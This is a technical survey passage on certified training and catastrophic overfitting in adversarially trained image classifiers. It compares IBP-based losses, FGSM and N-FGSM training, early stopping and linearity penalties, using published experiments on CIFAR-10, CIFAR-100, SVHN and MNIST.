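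Increasing network size helps certified training less, because the error in IBP's bounds grows exponentially with depth and complete verification becomes slower. Moderate increases still help. On MNIST at 0.3, going from a five-layer network to CNN7 cut the number of uncertified images from 771 to 620 for IBP and from 746 to 610 for MTL-IBP. Altstidl and colleagues found that enlarging SortNet took too much computation, so they tested size only on networks with ℓ2 certificates. The largest version of one of these, GloroNet, had about 1.5 points higher certified accuracy than the smallest when trained for long with extra data.

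The extra data in these experiments comes from a diffusion model, an image generator, trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images. Altstidl and colleagues used generated images for 70% of each training epoch. With the same long training, this raised the certified accuracy of SortNet without dropout (a technique against overfitting) from 36.50% to 41.78%. The gain is smaller over the best SortNet trained on the original images alone, which used dropout and reached 39.72%. They could run each configuration only once and estimate that a different seed or a small change in settings can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

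Adding more generated images soon stops helping. SortNet's certified accuracy was 41.76% with one million and 41.78% with ten million. In adversarial training, by contrast, Altstidl and colleagues report that Gowal and others gained about 2.5 points by going from one million to 100 million. Altstidl and colleagues think extra data helps certified training by narrowing the gap between accuracy on training images and on new ones, and that one million images close most of that gap. If so, only better methods or larger networks can raise certified accuracy further. Generated images may not help the methods in CTBENCH. In a first test on expressive losses, the family that includes MTL-IBP, adding them made the results much worse.

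## Catastrophic overfitting and the evidence from published certificates

Published certificates can also show that a network has avoided catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during single-step training. If a network has a certified accuracy of 35%, its accuracy under these attacks can't have collapsed to zero. It is harder to show that certified training prevented the collapse.

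### The discovery

Single-step attacks are attractive for training because they are cheap. Each update of the weights takes two gradient computations with FGSM, one for the attack and one for the weights, but eight with PGD-7. For years, though, researchers dismissed FGSM training because the resulting networks failed against PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that it can work, and they named the way it fails. They trained PreActResNet18, an 18-layer network with shortcut connections between layers, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and attacked it using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. Their results, in per cent, include:

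| Training attack | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the unaltered image | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12 minutes |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14 | 38.86 | 8 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12 minutes |
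| PGD-7 | 82.46 | 50.69 | 69 minutes |

The networks that ended at 0.00% had been reasonably robust earlier in training. Their accuracy under PGD then fell to zero within a couple of epochs, even on the training images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) defines this phenomenon as overfitting to the attack used in training, unlike ordinary overfitting, in which a network does well on its training images but badly on new ones. The paper reports that catastrophic overfitting also happens with a one-step attack other than FGSM.

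The collapse doesn't show up in the usual training statistics, because accuracy under the training attack goes up. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes a run in which the collapse came around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

For the same reason, a finished network can look robust when it is not. In *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, Li and Yu (2022) tested an FGSM-trained network that classified 88.6% of unaltered images correctly and 78.4% under FGSM, but 0.0% under both PGD and AutoAttack. Their PGD-trained network scored 78.0%, 50.1%, 43.9% and 43.4% on the same four tests, so the collapsed network looks better on the first two tests alone.

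Detecting the collapse requires only a slightly stronger attack. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on one batch of training images and stopped training when accuracy under this attack suddenly dropped. As the table shows, stopping early preserves much of the robustness but lowers standard accuracy by about 14 points.

### A margin with a dip

A one-dimensional example shows how a network can pass FGSM and fail PGD. Take an input with the single value 0 and let ε = 1, so that an attacker may move it to any t between −1 and 1. Suppose the network's margin there is

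m(t) = 2 |t − 0.5| − 0.4.

A small ReLU network can compute this exactly, since |t − 0.5| = ReLU(t − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − t). Some of its values are:

| t | −1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m(t) | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

The margin is positive at the centre and at both ends, but negative between 0.3 and 0.7. At 0 it slopes down to the right, so FGSM moves right by the full ε to 1, where the margin is 0.6, and the evaluator counts the input as robust. PGD with a step of 0.2 moves to 0.2 and then to 0.4, where the margin is −0.2 and the classifier is wrong. Further steps only alternate between 0.6 and 0.4, where the margin is negative.

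With two classes and cross-entropy, the loss at FGSM's point is 0.437, while the highest loss in the interval is 0.913. Training on FGSM's point lowers the loss there but does not prevent the dip from getting deeper.

No sound verifier can certify this input, because the network gives a wrong answer at 0.5. IBP's lower bound on the margin is −0.4, which is the exact minimum here, so the IBP loss is 0.913.

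Real networks develop dips like this. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) took the images that a network classified correctly both unchanged and after the full FGSM step, and tested 100 points between the two. They called the share of these images misclassified at any of those points "distortion". In networks trained with PGD-2 or with TRADES, another multi-step method, distortion stayed at zero. In a network trained on FGSM with a random start at 8/255, it appeared at epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD fell. It disappeared at around epoch 45 and the network recovered, but after about epoch 72 the network collapsed again and did not recover.

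*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi et al., 2026) varied the size of the FGSM step on a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but was high at 6/255.

### Lost linearity

FGSM misses the dip because the loss isn't linear, so its gradient changes within the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion use gradient alignment to measure how close a network is to linear. Gradient alignment is the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. It is 1 when the gradients all point the same way and near 0 when they are almost perpendicular. In the one-dimensional example, the gradient keeps its direction on three quarters of the interval and reverses on the rest, so the alignment is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

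In the run that collapsed around epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Untrained networks have high alignment, about 0.85 for the 18-layer network, which helps explain why FGSM training works at first.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, so it doesn't require a deep network. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which strongly amplifies small pixel noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the others'. Setting this filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they couldn't find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

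The strongest evidence that lost linearity is a cause of catastrophic overfitting, and not only a symptom, is an experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion. They added a penalty for low alignment, called GradAlign, to FGSM training on CIFAR-10. The networks then didn't collapse even at 32/255, although training took about three times as long. This doesn't explain why ordinary FGSM training pushes a network towards such a distorted loss. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the problem to a drift in the weights. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) explains it by a similarity to backdoor attacks, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger.

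### How noise delays the collapse

Random noise before the FGSM step postpones the collapse to larger radii, but researchers disagree about why.

Wong and colleagues suggested that noise makes the training examples more varied. Plain FGSM moves every pixel value by exactly ε, so the network never trains on anything between the original image and the edge of the box. After a collapse, the adversarial images that PGD finds do tend to lie in that region.

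The one-dimensional example shows how this could work. Each training example starts at a random point between −1 and 1, is shifted by a step of 1.25, and is moved back to the nearest end if it leaves the interval. It lands in the dip if it started between −0.95 and −0.55, so 20% of the training examples push the dip up. With a step of 2 or more, every example ends up at −1 or 1, and none lands in the dip. This matches the 0.00% in the table for a step of 16/255, which is 2ε.

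Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the explanation by moving PGD's training examples to corners of the box, where every pixel value has changed by exactly ε. The networks reached 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety isn't necessary if the attack searches well enough. (An interval has only two ends, but the box around a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3072 corners, many of which may be harmful.)

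They argued instead that noise helps because it makes the change smaller on average, and FGSM's linear approximation is better for small changes. At ε = 8/255, a random start followed by a step of 10/255 gives an average change about as large as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. When they trained with that smaller step and no noise, accuracy under PGD was 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with noise. Plain FGSM with the full step reached 36.35%. (They stopped all three early to avoid a collapse.)

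N-FGSM is a problem for this account. Its changes are larger because it uses stronger noise and no projection. If the noise and the step are roughly independent, the typical change at ε = 8/255 is about 12/255 per pixel value. Yet N-FGSM avoided the collapse in the experiments in *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022), while FGSM collapsed at larger radii with or without a random start. The N-FGSM networks had a smooth loss surface, much like those trained with GradAlign. De Jorge and colleagues think strong noise has the same effect as an explicit smoothness penalty, but they leave a full explanation to later work.

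Adding noise raises the perturbation size at which catastrophic overfitting begins, but doesn't prevent it at larger sizes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM works up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10, while FGSM with a random start works up to 9/255 and falls to 0% accuracy under attack at 10/255. De Jorge and colleagues saw random-start FGSM fail at 8/255 with the same type of network, so the limit depends on details of the training. N-FGSM has a limit too, averaging 0.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at 24/255 in experiments by De Palma, Durand and colleagues.

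### What a certificate says about collapse

Suppose a sound verifier gives a network a certified accuracy of c at radius ε. Then no permitted attack at that radius can reduce the network's accuracy on the same images below c. If its accuracy under FGSM is a, its accuracy under PGD or any other permitted attack is at most a − c lower. Li and Yu's collapsed network had a gap of 78.4 points between FGSM and PGD, which is possible only because its certified accuracy is zero to one decimal place.

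A certificate is a better test for collapse than a strong attack, because a high certified accuracy rules out a collapse under every permitted attack, including FGSM with a smaller step. A low certified accuracy doesn't imply a collapse, though.

The certificate leaves three kinds of failure open:

- **A fall from a higher value to c.** If accuracy under PGD was 50% halfway through training and 36% at the end, a certified accuracy of 35% is consistent with both. It also doesn't distinguish a sudden fall from the slow decline known as robust overfitting, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion regard as a separate problem.
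- **A collapse at a larger radius.** The one-dimensional input can have a certificate for any radius below 0.3, but not for a radius of 1.
- **A collapse earlier in training.** A certificate concerns one set of weights. If Kim and colleagues had certified their network at epoch 60, after it recovered, the result would have revealed nothing about the collapse at epoch 22.

Wong and colleagues' use of certificates shows why the radius matters. To convince sceptics that FGSM training with a random start produces real robustness, they trained small MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 and ran the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. At ε = 0.1, the verifier proved 96.8% of test images robust for FGSM training and 96.7% for PGD training. At 0.3, the radius used in training, verification took too long, so the evidence there is an accuracy of 88.77% under PGD, which is far from a collapse but does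 not prove robustness.

### Absence and prevention

A certificate can show that a network hasn't collapsed. To show that certified training prevented a collapse, one also needs a control run that does collapse, using the same network, data, schedule, radius and attack but with the certified term removed from the loss.

Pure IBP training is immune to catastrophic overfitting because its loss contains no attack to overfit to. That loss is also an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so it can't become small on a training image while a dip remains. In the one-dimensional example, it stays at 0.913 until the dip rises. This immunity doesn't make the network very robust, though.

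Hybrid losses such as MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP also include an attack, so they could fail in the same way. On the one-dimensional example with α = 0.01, MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.442, barely above the 0.437 from the attack alone, so the dip hardly affects the loss. In deep networks, the IBP loss can be many thousands of times larger than the attack loss, so even a small α may have a strong effect, but experiments are needed to determine whether it is enough to prevent a collapse.

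The hybrid-loss networks that De Palma, Bunel and colleagues published are worth checking for catastrophic overfitting. They used three losses: MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and CC-IBP. CC-IBP averages the score differences under attack with their IBP bounds before computing the loss. Most of these networks were trained against FGSM from a random start, with a step so large that the perturbed input always lay on the boundary of the box. Wong and colleagues had seen training with this kind of attack lead to a collapse at 8/255.

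The published networks did not collapse. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP had certified accuracies of 35.27% and 35.04%, just below that of MTL-IBP. Certified accuracies ranged from 26.09% to 26.39% on TinyImageNet at radius 1/255, and from 11.87% to 13.30% on downscaled ImageNet at the same radius.

These certificates alone don't show that the IBP term prevented catastrophic overfitting. Wong and colleagues trained an 18-layer network for 30 epochs. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues trained the seven-layer CNN7 on a much longer schedule and gradually increased the perturbation radius from zero. The single-step attack might not have caused catastrophic overfitting in those conditions, even without the IBP term.

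### The check on five published setups

De Palma, Durand and colleagues therefore trained CNN7 on the single-step attack alone, five times in each of five setups from the earlier work. The attack starts at a random point in the box, takes a step of 10ε and moves the result back into the box, so it always ends at a corner. They compared the average accuracy under AutoAttack with that of the best published network trained with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP. The results, in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals where they give them, are:

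| Setup | Single-step attack alone, mean of five runs | Best published network with an IBP term |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 83.84 ± 39.02 | 98.48 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.00 | 94.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 74.46 ± 0.44 | 69.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.00 | 36.50 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.92 ± 0.17 | 28.46 |

Comparing an average with the best of several networks favours the best network, especially because De Palma, Bunel and colleagues tuned on the evaluation images. The importance of this effect varies from row to row.

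Picking the best of a few networks matters little on MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Accuracies can't be negative, so an average of 0.00% means that all five runs collapsed. Selection might add a point or two, but it can't raise a typical 0% to 94% or 36%. At least one network in each setup therefore avoided the collapse that occurred in every run trained with the attack alone.

The table gives only the best network on CIFAR-10, but all three published networks at 8/255 have certified accuracies above 35%, so all three escaped catastrophic overfitting. If the IBP term made no difference and three of these eight networks were going to escape anyway, the chance that those three would be the ones with an IBP term is 1 in 56.

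That calculation is somewhat too generous, because researchers who tune for certified accuracy would discard a collapsed network and publish another. Repeated runs without such selection are better evidence. In CTBENCH, the certificates show that none of the three MTL-IBP runs at 8/255 collapsed, though Mao and colleagues may have used a different training attack.

It is also unclear which part of certified training produced the result. The published networks were trained with a special initialisation and an extra penalty that keeps IBP bounds small early in training. In their other CNN7 experiments, De Palma, Durand and colleagues used this penalty only for methods that compute IBP bounds. If they also left it out when they trained on the attack alone, the penalty may have contributed to the result along with the IBP term in the loss.

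The evidence from MNIST at 0.1 is much less clear, because the interval of ±39.02 points means the runs differed enormously. For example, four runs at about 98% and one at about 28% would give almost exactly this average and interval. If one run in five fails this way, the best of three networks would avoid the failure 99% of the time even if the IBP term did nothing, and all three would avoid it about half the time. De Palma, Durand and colleagues count MNIST at 0.1 as a third case of effective prevention, but a single good network is weak evidence when most runs without the IBP term may have been good too. Repeated runs with the IBP term would settle the question.

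In the last two setups, training with the attack alone did not collapse. The resulting network was 0.46 points more accurate than the best published network on TinyImageNet and 5.13 points more accurate on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, even though the comparison favours the published networks. But the 2/255 row doesn't isolate the effect of the IBP term, because the published networks in that setup were trained with an eight-step attack instead of the single-step one. They were also tuned for certified accuracy, so a different choice of α might have reduced accuracy under attack by less.

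The published networks are good evidence that certified training can prevent a collapse in two setups, both with a fairly large radius for their dataset, but they don't provide evidence that it is the best way to do so. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, N-FGSM, which computes no bounds, averages 37.76% accuracy under AutoAttack on the same type of network, 1.26 points more than the best of the published networks.

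## Experiments that add a certified loss to single-step training

The published certificates come from the seven-layer CNN7 and long training schedules. Most research on catastrophic overfitting uses a deeper network and much shorter training, so De Palma, Durand and colleagues also ran the test in that setting. They trained PreActResNet18, an 18-layer network, on single-step attacks, with and without an extra loss term that keeps IBP bounds small. Wong and colleagues had discovered catastrophic overfitting in this network. Training lasted 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 15 epochs on SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

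They tried three extra terms: the MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP losses, and ForwAbs, a cheaper penalty of their own. Each has a coefficient that sets its strength, and they chose it differently from one experiment to the next:

| Training attack | Dataset | Radius used for tuning | Rule for choosing the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 and 24/255, separately | smallest value that prevented a collapse, judged on the test set |
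| N-FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 24/255 | best AutoAttack accuracy on held-out training images, one seed |
| N-FGSM | CIFAR-100 | 24/255 | best average PGD-50 accuracy on held-out training images, five seeds, no strong collapse |
| N-FGSM | SVHN | 12/255 | the same as for CIFAR-100 |

In the N-FGSM experiments, they then retrained on the full training set five times at each of several radii, using the coefficient they had chosen for the largest radius each time.

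### ForwAbs

ForwAbs limits how wide the IBP ranges can become. Let δ_k be the widths of the ranges after the weighted sums in layer k. IBP multiplies the widths coming out of the previous ReLU by |W_k|. A ReLU can shorten a range but never lengthen it, so δ_k ≤ |W_k| δ_(k−1). Every pixel range is 2ε wide, and applying the inequality layer by layer gives

δ_n ≤ 2ε |W_n| |W_(n−1)| ⋯ |W_1| **1**,

where **1** is a vector of ones. ForwAbs adds up the entries on the right-hand side, multiplies the sum by a coefficient λ, and adds the result to the attack loss:

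L_ForwAbs = L_adv + λ × (sum of the entries of 2ε |W_n| ⋯ |W_1| **1**).

In the toy network with two cancelling units, the true margin is constant, but IBP gives it a range of width 2 and ForwAbs gives it a range of width 4. ForwAbs is looser than IBP here because it doesn't account for each ReLU reducing the width of its input range from 2 to 1.

Computing the ForwAbs penalty takes one pass through a copy of the network with the weights replaced by their absolute values and the biases and ReLUs removed. IBP needs about two passes, one for the midpoints of the ranges and one for their half-widths. The midpoints only determine where a ReLU cuts a range, so ForwAbs, which has no ReLUs in its copy, can skip them. The penalty therefore depends on the weights and ε but not on the image, except through the batch statistics used in batch normalisation. In timing tests on PreActResNet18, ForwAbs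 added little to the training time of N-FGSM, while MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP took almost as long as training with five-step PGD.

Although the penalty is crude, reducing it does tighten the IBP bounds. When De Palma, Durand and colleagues tuned λ to minimize the IBP loss at 8/255, ForwAbs reached about the same IBP loss as MTL-IBP. A strong penalty on the sum of the absolute weights didn't achieve this. ForwAbs seems to do better because, unlike the sum, it accounts for how the weights multiply across layers.

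### Why MTL-IBP is unstable on deep networks

IBP bounds loosen quickly with depth, so the average IBP loss on CIFAR-10 at 24/255 is about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ for an untrained PreActResNet18, compared with about 870,000 for an untrained CNN7. The coefficient of MTL-IBP has to offset these values, but Exp-IBP is much less sensitive to them because it uses logarithms.

De Palma, Durand and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy network that has two inputs, u and v, and n layers. The first layer computes ReLU(w(u − v)) and ReLU(w(v − u)). Each of the other n − 1 layers doubles both values, and the last one also adds 3 to the first score and 1 to the second. If the second class is correct, the margin is

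m = 2ⁿ⁻¹ w (v − u) − 2.

The unaltered input is u = −5, v = 5, and the attacker may change each value by up to 10, so v − u can fall as low as −10. IBP's lower bound on the margin is −2 − 10 × 2ⁿ⁻¹ w, which is exact here. The attack always returns u = v = 0, where the margin is −2 for every w, so the attack loss stays at 2.127. The total loss therefore varies with w only through the IBP term.

With 20 layers, the losses are:

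| w | IBP loss | MTL-IBP, α = 0.1 | MTL-IBP, α = 10⁻⁶ | Exp-IBP, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,242,882 | 524,290 | 7.37 | 9.27 |
| 0.001 | 5,245 | 526 | 2.13 | 4.64 |
| 0.000001 | 7.24 | 2.64 | 2.13 | 2.40 |

No single α works well at both ends of the range of w. With α = 0.1, the MTL-IBP loss starts above half a million, nearly all of it from the IBP term, and the attack loss has hardly any influence. With α = 10⁻⁶, the starting loss is manageable, but by w = 0.001 the total is within 0.01 of the attack loss. Reducing the IBP loss, which is still above 5,000, would then barely lower the total.

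Exp-IBP with α = 0.1 works across the whole range. Cutting the IBP loss to a tenth lowers the Exp-IBP loss by about 21% (a factor of 10^(−0.1)), whether the IBP loss starts at five million or fifty. In a five-layer version of the network, the IBP loss at w = 1 is only 162, so MTL-IBP is much easier to tune. This would explain why the two losses perform about equally well on CNN7.

The same difference appears on PreActResNet18. In an experiment that aimed for the tightest possible bounds at 8/255, Exp-IBP reduced the IBP loss on the training images from above 10¹⁷ in the first epoch to 2.67 in the second. The trained network had an IBP accuracy of almost 20%. With MTL-IBP, the lowest IBP loss on held-out images was 44.5. De Palma, Durand and colleagues reduced this to 9.89 by raising α and the radius for the bounds gradually over 25 epochs, but IBP still certified practically no images. Larger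 coefficients caused numerical errors or produced networks that gave every image the same label. Pure IBP training failed altogether in this setting.

### Preventing the collapse under FGSM

Plain FGSM is the hardest test because it adds no noise and collapses most easily. At 8/255, accuracy under a multi-step attack dropped to almost zero about halfway through training. At 24/255, it was already zero by epoch 3, while accuracy under FGSM was high.

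All three extra terms prevented the collapse at both radii. The smallest coefficients that worked at 8/255 and 24/255 were 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ for MTL-IBP, and 0.03 and 0.025 for Exp-IBP. At 8/255, the networks trained with MTL-IBP and ForwAbs were more robust under attack than the one trained with Exp-IBP, but at 24/255 the Exp-IBP network was the most robust. All three terms also worked at 24/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when a smooth function called SoftPlus replaced the ReLUs.

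These runs show that a suitable coefficient exists, but not how reliably it works, because De Palma, Durand and colleagues tried a series of coefficients directly on the CIFAR-10 test set and plotted only successful runs. The accuracies are therefore probably somewhat too high. The success at 24/255 is still unlikely to be luck, since plain FGSM failed almost immediately there and three different loss terms succeeded.

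The networks trained with MTL-IBP and ForwAbs had negligible IBP accuracy. Exp-IBP prevented the collapse only at coefficients that also made the IBP loss extremely low, so its networks did have some certified images. Training can avoid the collapse without producing certificates, at least from IBP, so the certificates can't be what prevents it. All three methods include a term that tightens the bounds, even when the bounds remain far too loose to prove anything.

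The PreActResNet18 networks trained with MTL-IBP or ForwAbs have no useful certificates, unlike the published CNN7 networks, so the only evidence against a collapse is that the attacks failed. A stronger verifier might certify some images, but the experiments used only IBP.

The control also has a flaw. The networks with an extra term started from a special initialisation that keeps IBP bounds small, but the networks trained on the attack alone started from the standard one, so the initialisation rather than the extra term could in principle have prevented the collapse. Two other results make this unlikely. In a later N-FGSM experiment, ForwAbs runs with the special initialisation showed signs of collapse until De Palma, Durand and colleagues increased λ. On CNN7 at 24/255, where both methods used the special initialisation, N-FGSM alone averaged 0.23% accuracy under AutoAttack and N-FGSM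 with ForwAbs averaged 14.39%.

### Tighter bounds and local linearity

De Palma, Durand and colleagues propose a link between IBP bounds and local linearity. Training on multi-step attacks is known to make the loss more linear around each image. In their CNN7 experiments at 24/255, it also reduced the average IBP loss, from about 3.3 million after N-FGSM training to 213,000 after five-step PGD training and 26,000 after ten-step PGD training. If linearity and tight bounds are linked, forcing the bounds to be tight might preserve the linearity that FGSM relies on.

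But tight bounds limit how steep a function is, not how much it bends. The product |W_n| ⋯ |W_1| that ForwAbs penalises is an upper limit on the slopes of the scores anywhere in the box. A steep function can still be straight. For example, the margin m(t) = 5 + 4t for t between −1 and 1 has an IBP range of width 8, yet FGSM finds its worst point exactly.

Still, limiting steepness can remove an adversarial example that FGSM misses. The one-dimensional margin with a dip was

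m(t) = 2 |t − 0.5| − 0.4,

which is 0.6 at the original input, t = 0, and −0.4 at t = 0.5. Suppose a penalty on the bounds reduces the slope from 2 to 0.5 and the attack loss keeps the margin at t = 0 unchanged. The margin becomes

m(t) = 0.5 |t − 0.5| + 0.35,

with a minimum of 0.35, so the classifier is now right everywhere in the interval. The width of the IBP range has fallen from 4 to 1.

Whether the function has become more linear depends on the measure. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's gradient alignment stays at 0.5, because the slope reverses at the same place as before. Li and Yu instead measure how far the loss differs from the straight-line prediction at the end of the FGSM step. When computed for the margin instead of the loss, this difference falls from 2 to 0.5. A certified loss could therefore stop a collapse by making the network flatter, without changing the directions of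 its gradients. But a flatter network has more trouble distinguishing similar images from different classes. Consistent with this, De Palma, Durand and colleagues found that their methods lowered standard accuracy, and by more when the IBP loss fell further.

The size of the IBP loss is not a reliable sign of collapse. The CNN7 networks trained with N-FGSM at 8/255 had an average IBP loss of 1.9 million and didn't collapse. At 24/255 the average was 3.3 million, less than twice as high, and the networks had almost no accuracy under AutoAttack. The two radii aren't strictly comparable, but any fixed threshold for collapse would have to lie in the narrow gap between these averages.

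There is stronger evidence that linearity is lost before the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues tracked the angle between the gradient used for the attack and the gradient at the resulting adversarial image. In an FGSM run on CIFAR-10, the two gradients began to diverge at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before a gap became visible between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD. Chao Pan's *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* compared the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack. The cosine of the angle between them fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and accuracy under PGD dropped only afterward.

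Pan also suggests why ordinary training doesn't correct the problem. He moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to their values after the collapse. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by a relative 69–77%. Because the loss hardly changes along this line, it provides almost no gradient to bring the weights back. An IBP term could provide one if the bounds loosen along the same line. Pan didn't measure IBP bounds, and De Palma, Durand and colleagues don't report local linearity for their networks, so no single experiment has yet tested whether tighter bounds lead to local linearity and whether that linearity prevents the collapse.

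### Results and failures with N-FGSM

N-FGSM is a more realistic starting point than plain FGSM because it becomes unreliable only at larger radii, which were 20/255 and 24/255 in these CIFAR-10 experiments. De Palma, Durand and colleagues found that all three extra terms prevented this failure and gave significantly higher accuracy under AutoAttack at both radii. At 24/255, that accuracy averaged 13.67% with Exp-IBP and 12.92% with ForwAbs over five runs.

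These accuracies are low. Exp-IBP scores less than four points above the 10% that a network would get by giving every image the same label, so avoiding collapse at this radius is a very modest achievement. Exp-IBP did at least provide certificates, and from 20/255 upwards its IBP accuracy was about as high as N-FGSM's average accuracy under AutoAttack.

The extra terms also made the networks less robust in settings where N-FGSM already worked well alone. At 12/255 on CIFAR-10, adding any of the three terms gave much lower accuracy under attack than N-FGSM alone. Much of this drop comes from using the coefficient tuned at 24/255 for every radius. If the coefficient were tuned at 12/255, it could be set to zero, which is the same as using N-FGSM alone.

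On CIFAR-100, preventing collapses did not always improve average robustness. All three terms made the results at 20/255 and 24/255 much more consistent between runs, which indicates that they stopped the collapses. But at 20/255 their average accuracy under AutoAttack was well below that of N-FGSM, even though some N-FGSM runs had collapsed. The extra term lowered accuracy in the runs that would not have collapsed, and this loss outweighed the gain in the others. When De Palma, Durand and colleagues varied the coefficients at 20/255 itself, they found values at which Exp-IBP and ForwAbs did better than N-FGSM on average. They used the test set to find these values, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new images.

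On SVHN, N-FGSM on its own never collapsed at the tested radii. Adding ForwAbs still raised accuracy under attack slightly but consistently, and adding Exp-IBP made almost no difference. MTL-IBP appeared to cause a collapse at 12/255, even though De Palma, Durand and colleagues had tuned at that radius, comparing coefficients over five seeds and excluding those with a strong collapse.

They attribute the poor result to MTL-IBP's sensitivity on deep networks. The coefficient they chose, 2.75 × 10⁻¹⁵, did not reduce the IBP loss enough. That explains why MTL-IBP didn't help, but not why it did worse than using no IBP term. The special initialisation may have contributed, since N-FGSM alone didn't use it here. After this failure, they dropped MTL-IBP from the rest of the study.

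### Early stopping and a direct penalty on nonlinearity

Early stopping, which Wong and colleagues had already used against the collapse, is a much simpler remedy. De Palma, Durand and colleagues tested it on the two settings in which N-FGSM had the lowest average accuracy of those where it collapsed. They held out 1,000 training images, measured accuracy on them under PGD-50 after every epoch, and saved the best network as well as the last. Accuracies under AutoAttack on the held-out images, in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals over five runs, were:

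| Setting | Method | Last network | Best network by PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20/255 | N-FGSM | 10.34 ± 5.43 | 12.80 ± 2.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 20/255 | with Exp-IBP | 15.88 ± 1.39 | 15.42 ± 2.37 |
| CIFAR-10, 20/255 | with ForwAbs | 14.22 ± 1.68 | 14.96 ± 1.29 |
| CIFAR-100, 24/255 | N-FGSM | 2.20 ± 2.29 | 4.34 ± 0.50 |
| CIFAR-100, 24/255 | with Exp-IBP | 3.74 ± 1.01 | 3.92 ± 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100, 24/255 | with ForwAbs | 4.14 ± 0.80 | 4.08 ± 0.78 |

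On CIFAR-10, both extra terms beat early stopping on average, but the intervals overlap in most of the comparisons. On CIFAR-100, N-FGSM with early stopping has the highest average, but the margin is too small to be meaningful. Early stopping nearly doubled N-FGSM's average there, about as much as either extra term did. De Palma, Durand and colleagues note that tuning the coefficients with early stopping in mind might change the result. They also increased λ for ForwAbs on CIFAR-10 after seeing signs of collapse in this experiment, which gives ForwAbs a small advantage.

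Early stopping also increases the computation per epoch by about half, because running PGD-50 on 1,000 images takes 50,000 gradient computations, while N-FGSM training on the other 49,000 takes about 98,000. With PGD-10, the increase would be only about a tenth.

A check that takes less compute can miss a failure, though. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast training methods at 8/255 and kept the network with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images from each run. One method, ELLE, averaged 50.74% on the CIFAR-10 test set under PGD-10, with a standard deviation of 3.46 points, but 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give this AutoAttack result. If that happened, PGD-10 failed to detect that the third network had practically no robustness.

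ELLE penalises nonlinearity directly. It takes two random points in the box and a third on the line between them, then penalises any difference between the loss at the third point and the corresponding weighted average of the losses at the other two. If the loss is linear, this difference is zero. In the one-dimensional example, the loss is 0.437 at both t = 0 and t = 1 but 0.913 at the midpoint, so a penalty on these three points would detect the dip that FGSM misses.

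De Palma, Durand and colleagues compared their methods with a variant called ELLE-A on PreActResNet18, with N-FGSM as the attack and the same tuning rules. ELLE-A prevented the collapse in every setting:

- On CIFAR-10, the three certified methods matched or beat it at 20/255 and above, and ForwAbs was at least competitive at every radius.
- On CIFAR-100, ELLE-A was clearly better than all three at every radius.
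- On SVHN, all the methods except MTL-IBP performed about equally well.

ELLE-A also usually reduced standard accuracy less. On the older graphics card used for the timings, it ran slightly faster than MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP and much slower than ForwAbs, but newer cards narrow the gap with ForwAbs.

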